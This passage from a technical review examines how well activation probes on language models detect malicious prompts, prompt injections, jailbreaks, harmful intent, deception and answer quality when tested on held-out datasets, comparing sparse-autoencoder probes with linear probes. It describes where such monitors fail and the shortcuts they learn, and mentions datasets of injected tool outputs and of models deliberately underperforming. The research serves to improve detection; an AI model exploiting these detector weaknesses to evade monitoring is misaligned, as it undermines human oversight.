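Here Dᵢ is the held-out dataset, f₋ᵢ is the probe trained on all the others, and M is the researcher's chosen score. After the last round, every prompt has a prediction from a probe that did not train on its dataset. AUROC needs both positives and negatives, but many of the datasets contain only one of the two, so Fomin pooled all the predictions and computed a single AUROC.

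For Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled score is the 0.912 reported earlier, compared with 0.996 in cross-validation with random splits. Fomin repeated the comparison on three more models, and the gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The two small Qwen models had the largest gaps, but they were also the only Qwen models tested, so either size or family could explain this. Fomin used LODO accuracy on the test results to choose each model's layer and token position, so the gaps may be somewhat larger on new data. The pooled score could also overstate the gaps, because it compares outputs from 17 separate probes and can fall when their scales differ, even if each probe ranks its own test set well.

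Six of the datasets have an official test split, which allows a comparison for each source. The two accuracy columns cover different samples from the same dataset, and the threshold is always 0.5.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
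| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The accuracies in the first column do not predict which datasets will have large drops. SafeGuard and Qualifire have similar accuracies there, but one loses about a point and the other loses 18. Results also varied by model. When InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, was held out, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Several benign datasets stayed near 100% whether or not they were held out, which shrinks the average gap.

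Training on a wider mix of data seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on one benign and one malicious dataset recognised at most 29% of HarmBench's harmful requests. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, recognised 42.8%, still less than half. The comparison is loose because the two classifiers also differed in other ways.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, so a fixed 0.5 was far off for some of them.

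Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and so has a commercial interest in how such detectors compare. The datasets and code are public. David and colleagues, a Zenity team that includes Fomin, later ran a test on 29 datasets. Five probe designs had mean AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes, compared with 0.998 in distribution.

A held-out dataset can still resemble the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, so training a probe on one can prepare it for the other. When Fomin held out both together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Doing the same for jailbreaks or hidden instructions lowered accuracy by a point or less. Holding out every dataset of one type can therefore be a harder test than holding out a single dataset. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates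 in other datasets, so the held-out sets were not entirely unseen.

### How a probe can learn the source

The eleven single-class datasets, in which the source determines the label, make up 61% of the collection. A classifier that used only a prompt's source dataset, and always predicted the more common label in that dataset, would be right about 90% of the time. This strategy works in cross-validation because every dataset appears in both training and test. It fails in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation because the held-out dataset is absent from training.

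The strategy works only if a classifier can identify a prompt's source dataset from activations, and Fomin trained a second classifier that could. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE latents and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

This shows that the shortcut is available to a probe, but not that the probe uses it. Fomin therefore found the 16 directions in activation space that best predict the dataset and measured how much of the malicious-prompt probe's weight vector lay along them. The share was modest, at 9.2% by norm, but far above the roughly 0.4% for random directions.

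Single-class datasets cannot fully explain the accuracy gap between cross-validation and LODO. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, where knowing a prompt's source doesn't settle its label. The definitions of malicious and benign may also differ between datasets, in which case some of the errors reflect inconsistent labels and no probe could avoid them.

The same problem arises outside security. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) examines probes that predict a language learner's proficiency from a piece of writing. Learners often write in response to an exam question that sets the topic, so within one collection a probe can use the topic to predict proficiency. Testing on a held-out collection lowers the score of a probe that does this, though it doesn't stop the probe from learning topics during training.

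### Which latents depend on a single dataset

LODO also produces a series of slightly different probes, and comparing their weights can show which inputs depend on a particular dataset. Fomin did this with probes on SAE latents, because a researcher can look up the text that activates a latent and try to interpret it. The retention of latent j is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is its weight in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is held out. Fomin leaves out latents with almost no weight and limits the ratio to between 0 and 2.

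Suppose a latent has a full weight of 2.0, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 1.8 when each of three datasets is held out in turn. Its retention is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9. Another latent has the same full weight, but its held-out weights are 2.1, 1.9 and 0.1. Its retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, because the probe gave it almost no weight without the third dataset.

Fomin counts a latent as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

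Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack based on firing rates alone. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav dataset.

A latent can also have low retention without being spurious. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset, and it supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the collection. Without Mosscap, a latent that responds to any attempt to extract a password would lose most of its weight, and so would a latent that responds only to the system prompt that Mosscap's examples share. Only the first would be useful on new data, but both could have the same retention. The metric is therefore better for choosing which latents to examine than for proving that they are spurious.

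The flagged latents also do not explain the LODO gap. Removing all of them lowered the average AUROC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other latents made up for the loss. Fomin does not claim that the flagged latents cause the gap.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources. The first six below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

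| Remedy | Change in aggregate LODO accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training against a classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 points |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
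| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 or −0.1 points |
| Zeroing the 22 shortcut latents on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 points |

The adversarial training in the first row was unstable. Fomin found no setting that improved accuracy consistently across random seeds, but the search was not exhaustive, so a better version may exist.

The most informative failure was removing the dataset directions, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some of the information that identifies an attack. This is plausible because a style of attack often appears in only one dataset in this collection.

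### Training on a different task

Every LODO probe is trained and tested on prompts labelled malicious or benign. A harder test also changes the language model's task. Joe Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift, a set of training and test splits, for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and used it to train over 2,000 uncertainty probes, which predict how good a model's answer is. The probes' target stays the same, but the model may be answering questions in the training data and summarising text in the test data, or the other way round.

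The quality of an answer is not always a yes-or-no matter. The team mostly measured it with AlignScore, an automatic score for whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference. Since there is no positive class, AUROC doesn't apply directly, and they used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To compute it, they discard answers one by one, starting with the one that the probe rates least reliable, and track the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is AUC_unc in

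PRR = (AUC_unc − AUC_rnd) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_rnd)

AUC_rnd is the area for a random order, and AUC_oracle is the area for the ideal order, which discards the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 matches the ideal order, 0 matches a random order, and a negative value is worse than random.

For example, with three right answers and one wrong one, a random order keeps the expected quality at 0.75. The ideal order discards the wrong answer first, so quality is 0.75 before any discards and 1 after one, two or three, for an average of 0.94. If the probe discards the wrong answer second, the average is 0.85 and the PRR is 0.56. If it discards the wrong answer third, the PRR is −0.11.

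ProbeDrift has five settings, each with 1,800 training examples. The table gives the training data for one test set, SciQ, a set of science questions. The scores are PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test sets with short answers. The baseline is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. It needs no training, so its score is the same in every row.

| Setting | Training data for SciQ | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Untrained baseline |
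|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | SciQ | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Leave-one-out | Nine other datasets, including some summarisation | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, same task | Medical questions | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | Dialogue summaries | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe, a small neural network, beat the baseline only when it trained on data from the same source as the test set. Its score fell to 0.46 when it trained on a mix of other datasets, and to between 0.26 and 0.35 in the three harder settings. The pattern was similar on Gemma-2-9B, where the baseline scored 0.64. Only one tested method beat the baseline out of distribution on short answers, and it did so on one model, in the leave-one-out setting. That method includes the baseline as a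 component.

Stacey and colleagues rank the settings from nearest to farthest, but the scores do not follow that order. Training on several datasets from a different task worked better than training on one from the same task, perhaps because variety also matters. The differences among the three hardest settings may be partly noise, because the main results come from a single random seed. In a check on three datasets, the score for different-task training was 0.30 with the original seed and averaged 0.22 over five seeds. The fall from 0.63 is much too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

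The team's remedy, Hybrid Back-Off, measures how far an example's activations lie from the training data and relies more on the baseline as the distance grows. On Llama's short answers, it scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.57 in the harder ones. The 0.57 matches the baseline, so the method's main benefit far from the training data is that it stops relying on the probe.

On long answers, such as summaries, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 in distribution and at most 0.12 elsewhere. The baseline scored −0.01, no better than chance. But this result depends heavily on how the answers are marked. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the team used GPT-5 instead of AlignScore to mark answers for both training and testing. The probe then scored 0.69 in distribution, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 with different-task training. Some of the apparent failure on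 long answers may therefore come from AlignScore, whose marks for long answers agreed less well with a human's in a small check.

### Choices that matter only out of distribution

Stacey and colleagues compared probes on the middle and last layers of six language models, averaging over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The choice of layer made little difference in distribution, where the middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.59 and the last-layer probe had 0.55. It made a large difference when the probes were trained on a different task, with scores of 0.20 for the middle layer and 0.05 for the last.

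The choice of tokens had a similar effect. Averaging the activations over all the answer's tokens gave 0.59 in distribution, and using only the last token gave 0.57. After different-task training, averaging gave 0.20 and the last token gave 0.08. Some models were exceptions; on Qwen-2.5-3B, for instance, later layers did better than the middle one.

Researchers normally make these choices on validation data from the training sources, where a difference of 0.02 or 0.04 looks unimportant. They might pick the last token because it is simpler, and the validation results would give them no reason not to. By contrast, more elaborate probes and more training data added little robustness. With different-task training, the middle-layer probe's score on Llama fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice as many examples and rose to 0.32 with four times as many.

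### Refitting a probe on the new data

A probe can fail on new data even though the activations still contain the relevant information. A researcher can check for this by training a fresh probe on the new data and testing whether it performs well where the old one failed.

Stacey and colleagues ran this check with a heavily constrained linear probe, which first compresses the activations to two dimensions. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality on Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores is for the refitted probe, and the other two are for transferred probes.

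| Test data | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on nine other datasets | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The clearest case is PubMedQA, where the transferred probes were not useful but a refitted probe had a correlation of 0.35. The activations therefore contained some information about quality, though possibly less than for the other two datasets, where the correlations were higher. Most of the loss under shift still comes from a learned direction that does not carry over.

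A refitted probe is trained and tested on the same source, so its good score may rest on a new shortcut. On PubMedQA, for example, the model sometimes answers only "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gives those answers low marks, so a refitted probe could gain part of its score by recognising bare answers. Stacey and colleagues found that telling bare answers from longer ones was not enough for good performance, and that better and worse answers were still partly separable among the longer ones. In general, a successful refit shows that something in the activations predicts the label on the new data, but it may not be the property the researcher had in mind.

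Other experiments suggest that a direction that works across sources often exists, but that training on one source fails to find it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the types of data together did well on every type, including those where single-type probes had failed. This shows that one linear direction can work for all of these types, though it is not a held-out test because the probe was trained on examples of each.

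Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find such directions using the training data. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the directions along which the training data varies most, and trained probes on only a few. With the right components, a transferred probe did almost as well on three held-out deception datasets as a probe trained on the test distribution.

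Choosing the right few components is the hard part. Yoo and Skapars used a language model to judge whether the contrast between examples at the two ends of each component looked like a general sign of deception. Probes on the top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary transferred probe and the best-case reference on a dataset about reports of insider trading, but only 25% on one about models that deliberately underperform. The components that ordinary probes weighted most seemed to encode surface features of the source data.

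The malicious-prompt results are consistent with this. When Wang and colleagues asked three language models whether prompts were safe, the models labelled at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench correctly. Classifiers trained on the same models' activations missed most of the prompts in those two datasets.

### How earlier papers tested robustness

Published claims about the robustness of uncertainty probes conflict, and differences in test design may explain much of this. Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 probing papers from 2024 onwards. Three had no out-of-distribution test. No two of the other 13 used the same combination of datasets, and about half tested only one kind of shift. Many used the leave-one-out setting, which was the easiest of the four shifts in ProbeDrift for most methods on short answers.

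Many papers also left out strong baselines. Of the 13 papers, 46% had no baseline based on the model's own output probabilities, and 61% had no simple probe on a middle layer. Seven papers reported that their method beat every baseline out of distribution, on average, but none of them included both an output-probability baseline and a middle-layer probe. Those two were the hardest to beat when Stacey and colleagues tested baselines on short answers.

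## Sparse autoencoder probes compared with linear probes on scarce, unbalanced and shifted data

A linear probe on raw activations has thousands of weights, so it can combine many weak patterns, including shortcuts. Several research teams hoped that a probe on SAE latents would be less prone to this. If each latent stands for a concept that the model uses, a probe limited to a few latents can use only the concepts that matter most for the task, and these should still predict the label on new data. For example, a detector of harmful requests might use latents for violence and danger rather than a shortcut such as the presence of question marks.

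Such a result would also be evidence about SAEs themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell whether an SAE has recovered meaningful concepts, because nobody has an independent list of the concepts in a language model. Testing whether SAEs help on a practical task provides an indirect check.

SAE probes lose some information because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. An ordinary probe should therefore perform better when there is plenty of clean, balanced data from one source. Researchers hoped that in harder conditions, the benefit of using a few meaningful inputs would outweigh the lost information.

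### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder probes with linear probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the team repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe in the main comparison reads the activation at the last token of the prompt.

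The team built each SAE probe in two steps. For every latent j, it computed

dⱼ = | mean of fⱼ over positives − mean of fⱼ over negatives |

on the training set, where fⱼ is the latent's activation, and kept the k latents with the largest dⱼ. It then trained a logistic regression on those k numbers, with a penalty on the total size of the weights.

This rule can miss good latents. One that averages 3.0 on positives and 0.5 on negatives has a d of 2.5, so it ranks above one that averages 1.0 on positives and never fires on negatives, even if the second is the more reliable sign. But the rule probably did not decide the outcome, because Smith and colleagues tried both this rule and selection by regression in their own experiment and got similar results.

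The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from each of three SAEs, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. In preliminary runs, probes did better when they used more latents and when the SAE had more latents active per token, while dictionary size hardly mattered. The team looked at test scores when making these choices, which slightly favours the SAEs.

For comparison, the team applied five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. It tried ten settings of each. Logistic regression had the best test score most often.

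### The quiver-of-arrows test

With six SAE probes and five baselines, a researcher could simply compare the best test score on each side. But nobody who has to choose a probe knows the test scores in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, like an archer with an extra arrow in the quiver. They chose the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates, chose again by validation AUROC and recorded the new test AUROC. The gain is

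Δ = AUROC_test(winner among baselines and SAE probes) − AUROC_test(winner among baselines)

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.92 on test data. If the best SAE probe scores 0.92 on validation data, the practitioner keeps the baseline and Δ is zero. If it scores 0.94 on validation data but 0.90 on test data, the practitioner switches to it and Δ is −0.02. An extra method can therefore lower the test score when it looks better on validation data than it is.

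In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe their final results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones. SAE probes had seemed to win on noisy data, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers chose methods by validation score instead of test score.

The test somewhat disadvantages SAE probes because it adds six candidates, any of which could do well on validation data by luck. But the best SAE probe still did worse than the best baseline when the team compared them directly. The team had also picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A reader commenting on the post suggested offering every method at several layers, and the person who replied agreed that the fixed layer somewhat favours ordinary probes but expected little effect.

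A more basic limit is that the validation data must resemble the test data. If a researcher flips some of the training labels, some validation labels are wrong too, so a method can score higher by reproducing the errors. If the test prompts come from a new distribution, validation scores do not reliably predict which method will perform well on them, as with the choice of layer for Stacey and colleagues' uncertainty probes. In these two regimes, Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe they fixed beforehand.

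| Regime | What the team varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced training examples) | Quiver of arrows | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver of arrows | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95% | Quiver of arrows | No gain |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped labels from 0% to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
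| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Loss |

### Scarce data, rare positives and wrong labels

In standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the quiver slightly lowered the average test score. The team expected this because its hypothesis was about the harder regimes. In those regimes, SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, but adding them still did not improve the average test score.

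This count means little when there are very few examples. Almost any method can separate two training examples perfectly, so most candidates tie, and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The test scores are still informative, because where the tie-break replaced the best baseline with an SAE probe, Δ measures which of the two generalises better from a few examples. On average, the SAE probes had no advantage.

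To test class imbalance, the team varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in steps of five points, using the same share in the training and test sets. Since AUROC does not depend on the mix of test examples, any systematic change in the scores comes from training on unbalanced data. SAE probes won on validation more often at the extreme ratios, which may be partly due to chance. With 1,000 training examples and 5% positives, a 20% validation slice has only about ten positives, and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 for an AUROC of 0.9. Differences between methods are less noisy because all eleven are scored on the same positives, but chance can still determine which method scores highest when the scores are close.

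This design cannot show how many of a probe's alarms would be correct. At 5% prevalence, a probe that catches half the positives has a precision of about 72% if its false positive rate is 1%, and about 47% if the rate is 3%. Two such probes could have nearly the same AUROC, because their ROC curves need to differ only at false positive rates of a few percent or less. An SAE probe could therefore be clearly better or worse than a linear probe for monitoring even where these results show similar AUROCs. The experiment's rarest class, at 5%, is also probably several times more common than harmful prompts on a real service.

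When the team flipped training labels, the SAE probe had the higher test score on many individual datasets but not on average. The study's averages don't support Smith and colleagues' interpretation that it found an advantage for SAE probes when labels are highly corrupted and potentially when data are scarce.

A more promising result came from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, whose labels include natural errors. One latent in the largest SAE appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the official label did look ungrammatical. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is officially labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the official labels. Some of that 25% may be errors by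 the models, since CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement when they compared the labels with native speakers' judgments.

The team then trained three classifiers on the official labels and tested them against the majority verdicts. On the sentences with wrong official labels, the single latent did best, then a probe with 128 latents, then logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels. Its lead may not show that sparse probes resist bad labels, because any classifier that fits the official labels loosely has an advantage where those labels are wrong. Random guessing would be right half the time on those sentences, while a perfect fit to the official labels would always be wrong.

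### Altered names, other languages and harder sentences

To study covariate shift, the team trained probes on the original version of eight datasets and tested them on 300 altered examples. Three tasks concern historical figures (whether they are male, American or politicians), and the altered examples change the form of the names or use cartoon characters. In three others, the probe detects whether a text contains a phrase such as "living room", and the altered examples are in another language. The last two tasks cover grammar and logical entailment, and their altered examples come from existing "extreme" versions of the tests.

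SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression, contrary to the hypothesis. The team used an SAE with an average of 114 active latents per token because the website Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents. This SAE was not the strongest candidate, since SAEs with more active latents had made better probes in the preliminary runs.

The team considered two explanations. The SAE probes might have used shortcut latents, or they might have used relevant latents that stopped working on the altered prompts. To test the first, the team took three tasks on which SAE probes did badly and built a probe for each from its top eight latents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent based on the text that activates it, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The team told o1 how the prompts would be altered and asked it to mark down latents that looked spurious.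 It then removed latents from the probes, starting with the lowest-ranked. If those latents were shortcuts, removing them should have raised the score on the altered prompts.

Keeping only the top latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. The preprint's main text reports an increase of 0.077 on the task about politicians. This should almost certainly be a decrease, because the same passage concludes that the task needs all eight latents and the appendix lists it as the one case where pruning failed.

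The gains from pruning are small compared with the losses from the shift. On the "living room" task, the top latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on French ones, so pruning recovered 0.024 of a drop of more than 0.35. An AUROC of 0.64 on 300 examples, half of them positive, also has a standard error of about 0.03. The ranking was imperfect too. The latent that o1 ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on French prompts, at 0.65.

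The second explanation fits better. The team translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the top latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and did not fire on the French one at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", is accurate for English text but too broad for text in general. Because the latent covers only part of the concept, a probe limited to it cannot use whatever else in the activations marks a living room in French, whereas a dense probe may pick up some of it.

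Other latents in the study were shortcuts. One that activates on strings of numbers distinguished headlines published during Barack Obama's presidency from other headlines with an AUROC of 0.78. A single latent scored about 0.99 on each of three news-topic tasks, which the team attributes to prompt length. A probe that uses only one latent can therefore be easy to interpret and still depend on something unrelated to the question.

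### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested the same hypothesis in more depth on one task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used the cleaned-up HarmBench and Alpaca data. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the 113-dataset study, so the two results are not fully independent.

The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests inside several styles of jailbreak, and alarming text inside harmless tasks such as counting words. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other sources, including AdvBench, internal chat data and a benchmark of innocent prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. These examples also used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms for the main words of an alarming text. The team tried to put the weaker jailbreaks in the training set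 to make the test harder.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD set. The best probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples from the same distribution, but they were clearly worse on the OOD set. If tested only on a random split, these SAE probes and the linear probe would have looked nearly equal.

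The team suspected that the original SAEs lacked concepts specific to chatbot conversations, because they had been trained on ordinary text. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Several variations on the fine-tuning made no clear difference.

An SAE probe can do worse than a linear probe because it uses few latents or because the SAE has lost information. To isolate the second cause, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, with no limit on its inputs, and compared it with the linear probe on the original activations. The table shows the drop in score.

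| SAE | Training data | In-distribution test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The drop of 0.0018 in distribution looks negligible, but out of distribution the score falls from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs instead of about 0.1%. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. The probe could also have learned a worse direction from reconstructions that still contained the information. Refitting a probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

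The experiment left SAE probes little room to outperform the linear probe, which already scored 0.999. SAE probes were also hypothesized to avoid shortcuts, and the team accepts that removing the shortcuts beforehand put them at a slight disadvantage. Still, SAE probes might well have relied on the question marks in the original data, because a rule that keeps the latents with the largest difference would probably have selected the question-mark latent. In this experiment, a person guarded against the shortcut by reading the list of latents.

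Smith and colleagues later became unsure whether even an ideal SAE probe should outperform a linear probe in this comparison. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends partly on what the labellers count as harmful. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts poorly or missed some of them. An SAE may represent shortcuts just as well as the concepts a researcher wants, in which case limiting the number of latents would not favour the right ones. The team suspects a mixture of these causes.

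In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on malicious prompts, SAE probes also did worse than probes on raw activations, with a pooled AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.912. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

### Evidence in favour of SAE probes

A team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken had earlier found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues offer two reasons why their own results differ. First, the Anthropic team used a single dataset, and SAE probes also beat the baselines on a few of the 113 datasets in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. Second, the Anthropic team used the whole prompt instead of the last token, taking the highest value across all tokens for each latent and for each entry in the raw activation vector. This suits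 latents, which ideally correspond to concepts, but not single entries of an activation vector, which usually have no meaning of their own.

To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token won 2.2% of the time. With the highest activation from any token, they won 19.6% of the time against baselines that still used only the last token. The team then gave the baselines access to the whole prompt too, with a probe that computes

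score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ)

where xₜ is the activation at token t and v is a learned direction. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose activations match a second learned direction. After this change, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from seeing more of the prompt.

The same issue affects a favourable result by Gallifant and colleagues (2025), which Kantamneni and colleagues discuss. In that study, SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets when they used every latent, combined information from all tokens, and recorded only whether each latent exceeded a threshold. The baselines read a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the threshold in their own setting, it made SAE probes worse. Probes that use every latent also don't test whether probes generalise better when they rely on a few concepts.

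Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues, on different grounds, that the negative studies may have underrated SAEs because they mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little distribution shift. To detect personally identifiable information, Goodfire trained probes on synthetic data and tested them on production data. Neither of the two studies above covers this kind of shift, which matters to many companies. Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in the result. Its criticism also fits the earlier studies only in part, because Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels and Smith and colleagues built their experiment around distribution shift.

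Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, see strong potential for SAEs to improve generalisation in vision models. Their conclusion doesn't settle the question for language models.

Better SAEs might also change how SAE probes compare with linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant. Probing may not be sensitive enough to detect gradual progress. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 audit of a widely used set of SAE tests, found that one version of sparse probing was the most reliable measure it examined, but that even this version was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

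In these studies, SAEs succeeded most consistently at finding faults in data. In a set of human-written and AI-generated texts, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same problem without an SAE by running a logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at what activated it most. Kantamneni and Engels found the SAE route considerably easier. They also believe the probe-based method would miss some shortcuts, such as one that is only the second or third most important pattern, because a single probe merges everything it has learned into one direction.

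Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but are especially powerful for discovering new ones. This accounts for most of the results above, since harmful intent was a known concept with labelled examples, while nobody had thought to look for question marks.

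### Does sparse probing test SAEs at all?

Neel Nanda has described the early hopes for SAEs as very ambitious. SAEs were supposed to find unexpected concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break activations down completely. Nanda saw OOD probing as a concrete test of the last two hopes. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed in an exchange that he later copied into the comments on the DeepMind post.

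Marks expects that even a perfect SAE, with understandable latents and nothing missing, might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He sees the experiments as testing whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts. He thinks this claim might have been true, but he finds the arguments for it somewhat weak and notes that it is not specifically about SAEs. If it is false, he thinks that shows more about the limits of interpretability on such tasks than about the limits of SAEs.

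Another commenter on the post suggested that an SAE might find the model's own concept of harm, and that this concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A linear probe trained on labels can adjust to the benchmark's definition, while a probe on one or two latents cannot. The SAE probe would then score worse even though the SAE had described the model correctly.

Nanda replied that the probing work was only one reason for his lower opinion of SAEs. Attempts at other tasks had also failed, SAEs had shown several technical faults, and their few successes seemed niche or contrived. He argued that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with SAE probes that came close to linear ones. The large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either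 because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

Marks is right that the main comparison tests two assumptions together, that SAEs find the right concepts and that a few concepts suffice, so researchers cannot tell from a failure which one to drop. But other results in the same studies concern SAEs more directly. The probe on reconstructed activations had no limit on its inputs, so its loss of 0.048 cannot come from sparsity in the probe. The "living room" latent failed on French because it was narrower than its description. Neither result depends on the claim that Marks doubts, and both are evidence that these SAEs, at least, do not give a crisp and complete decomposition.

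In Marks's view, a fair test would have a person use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. The pruning experiment came close to this, but o1 made the decisions instead of a person. Pruning produced small gains on two tasks and a loss on the third. The experiment covered only eight latents per task, so it is weak evidence about what a careful person could do with a full dictionary.

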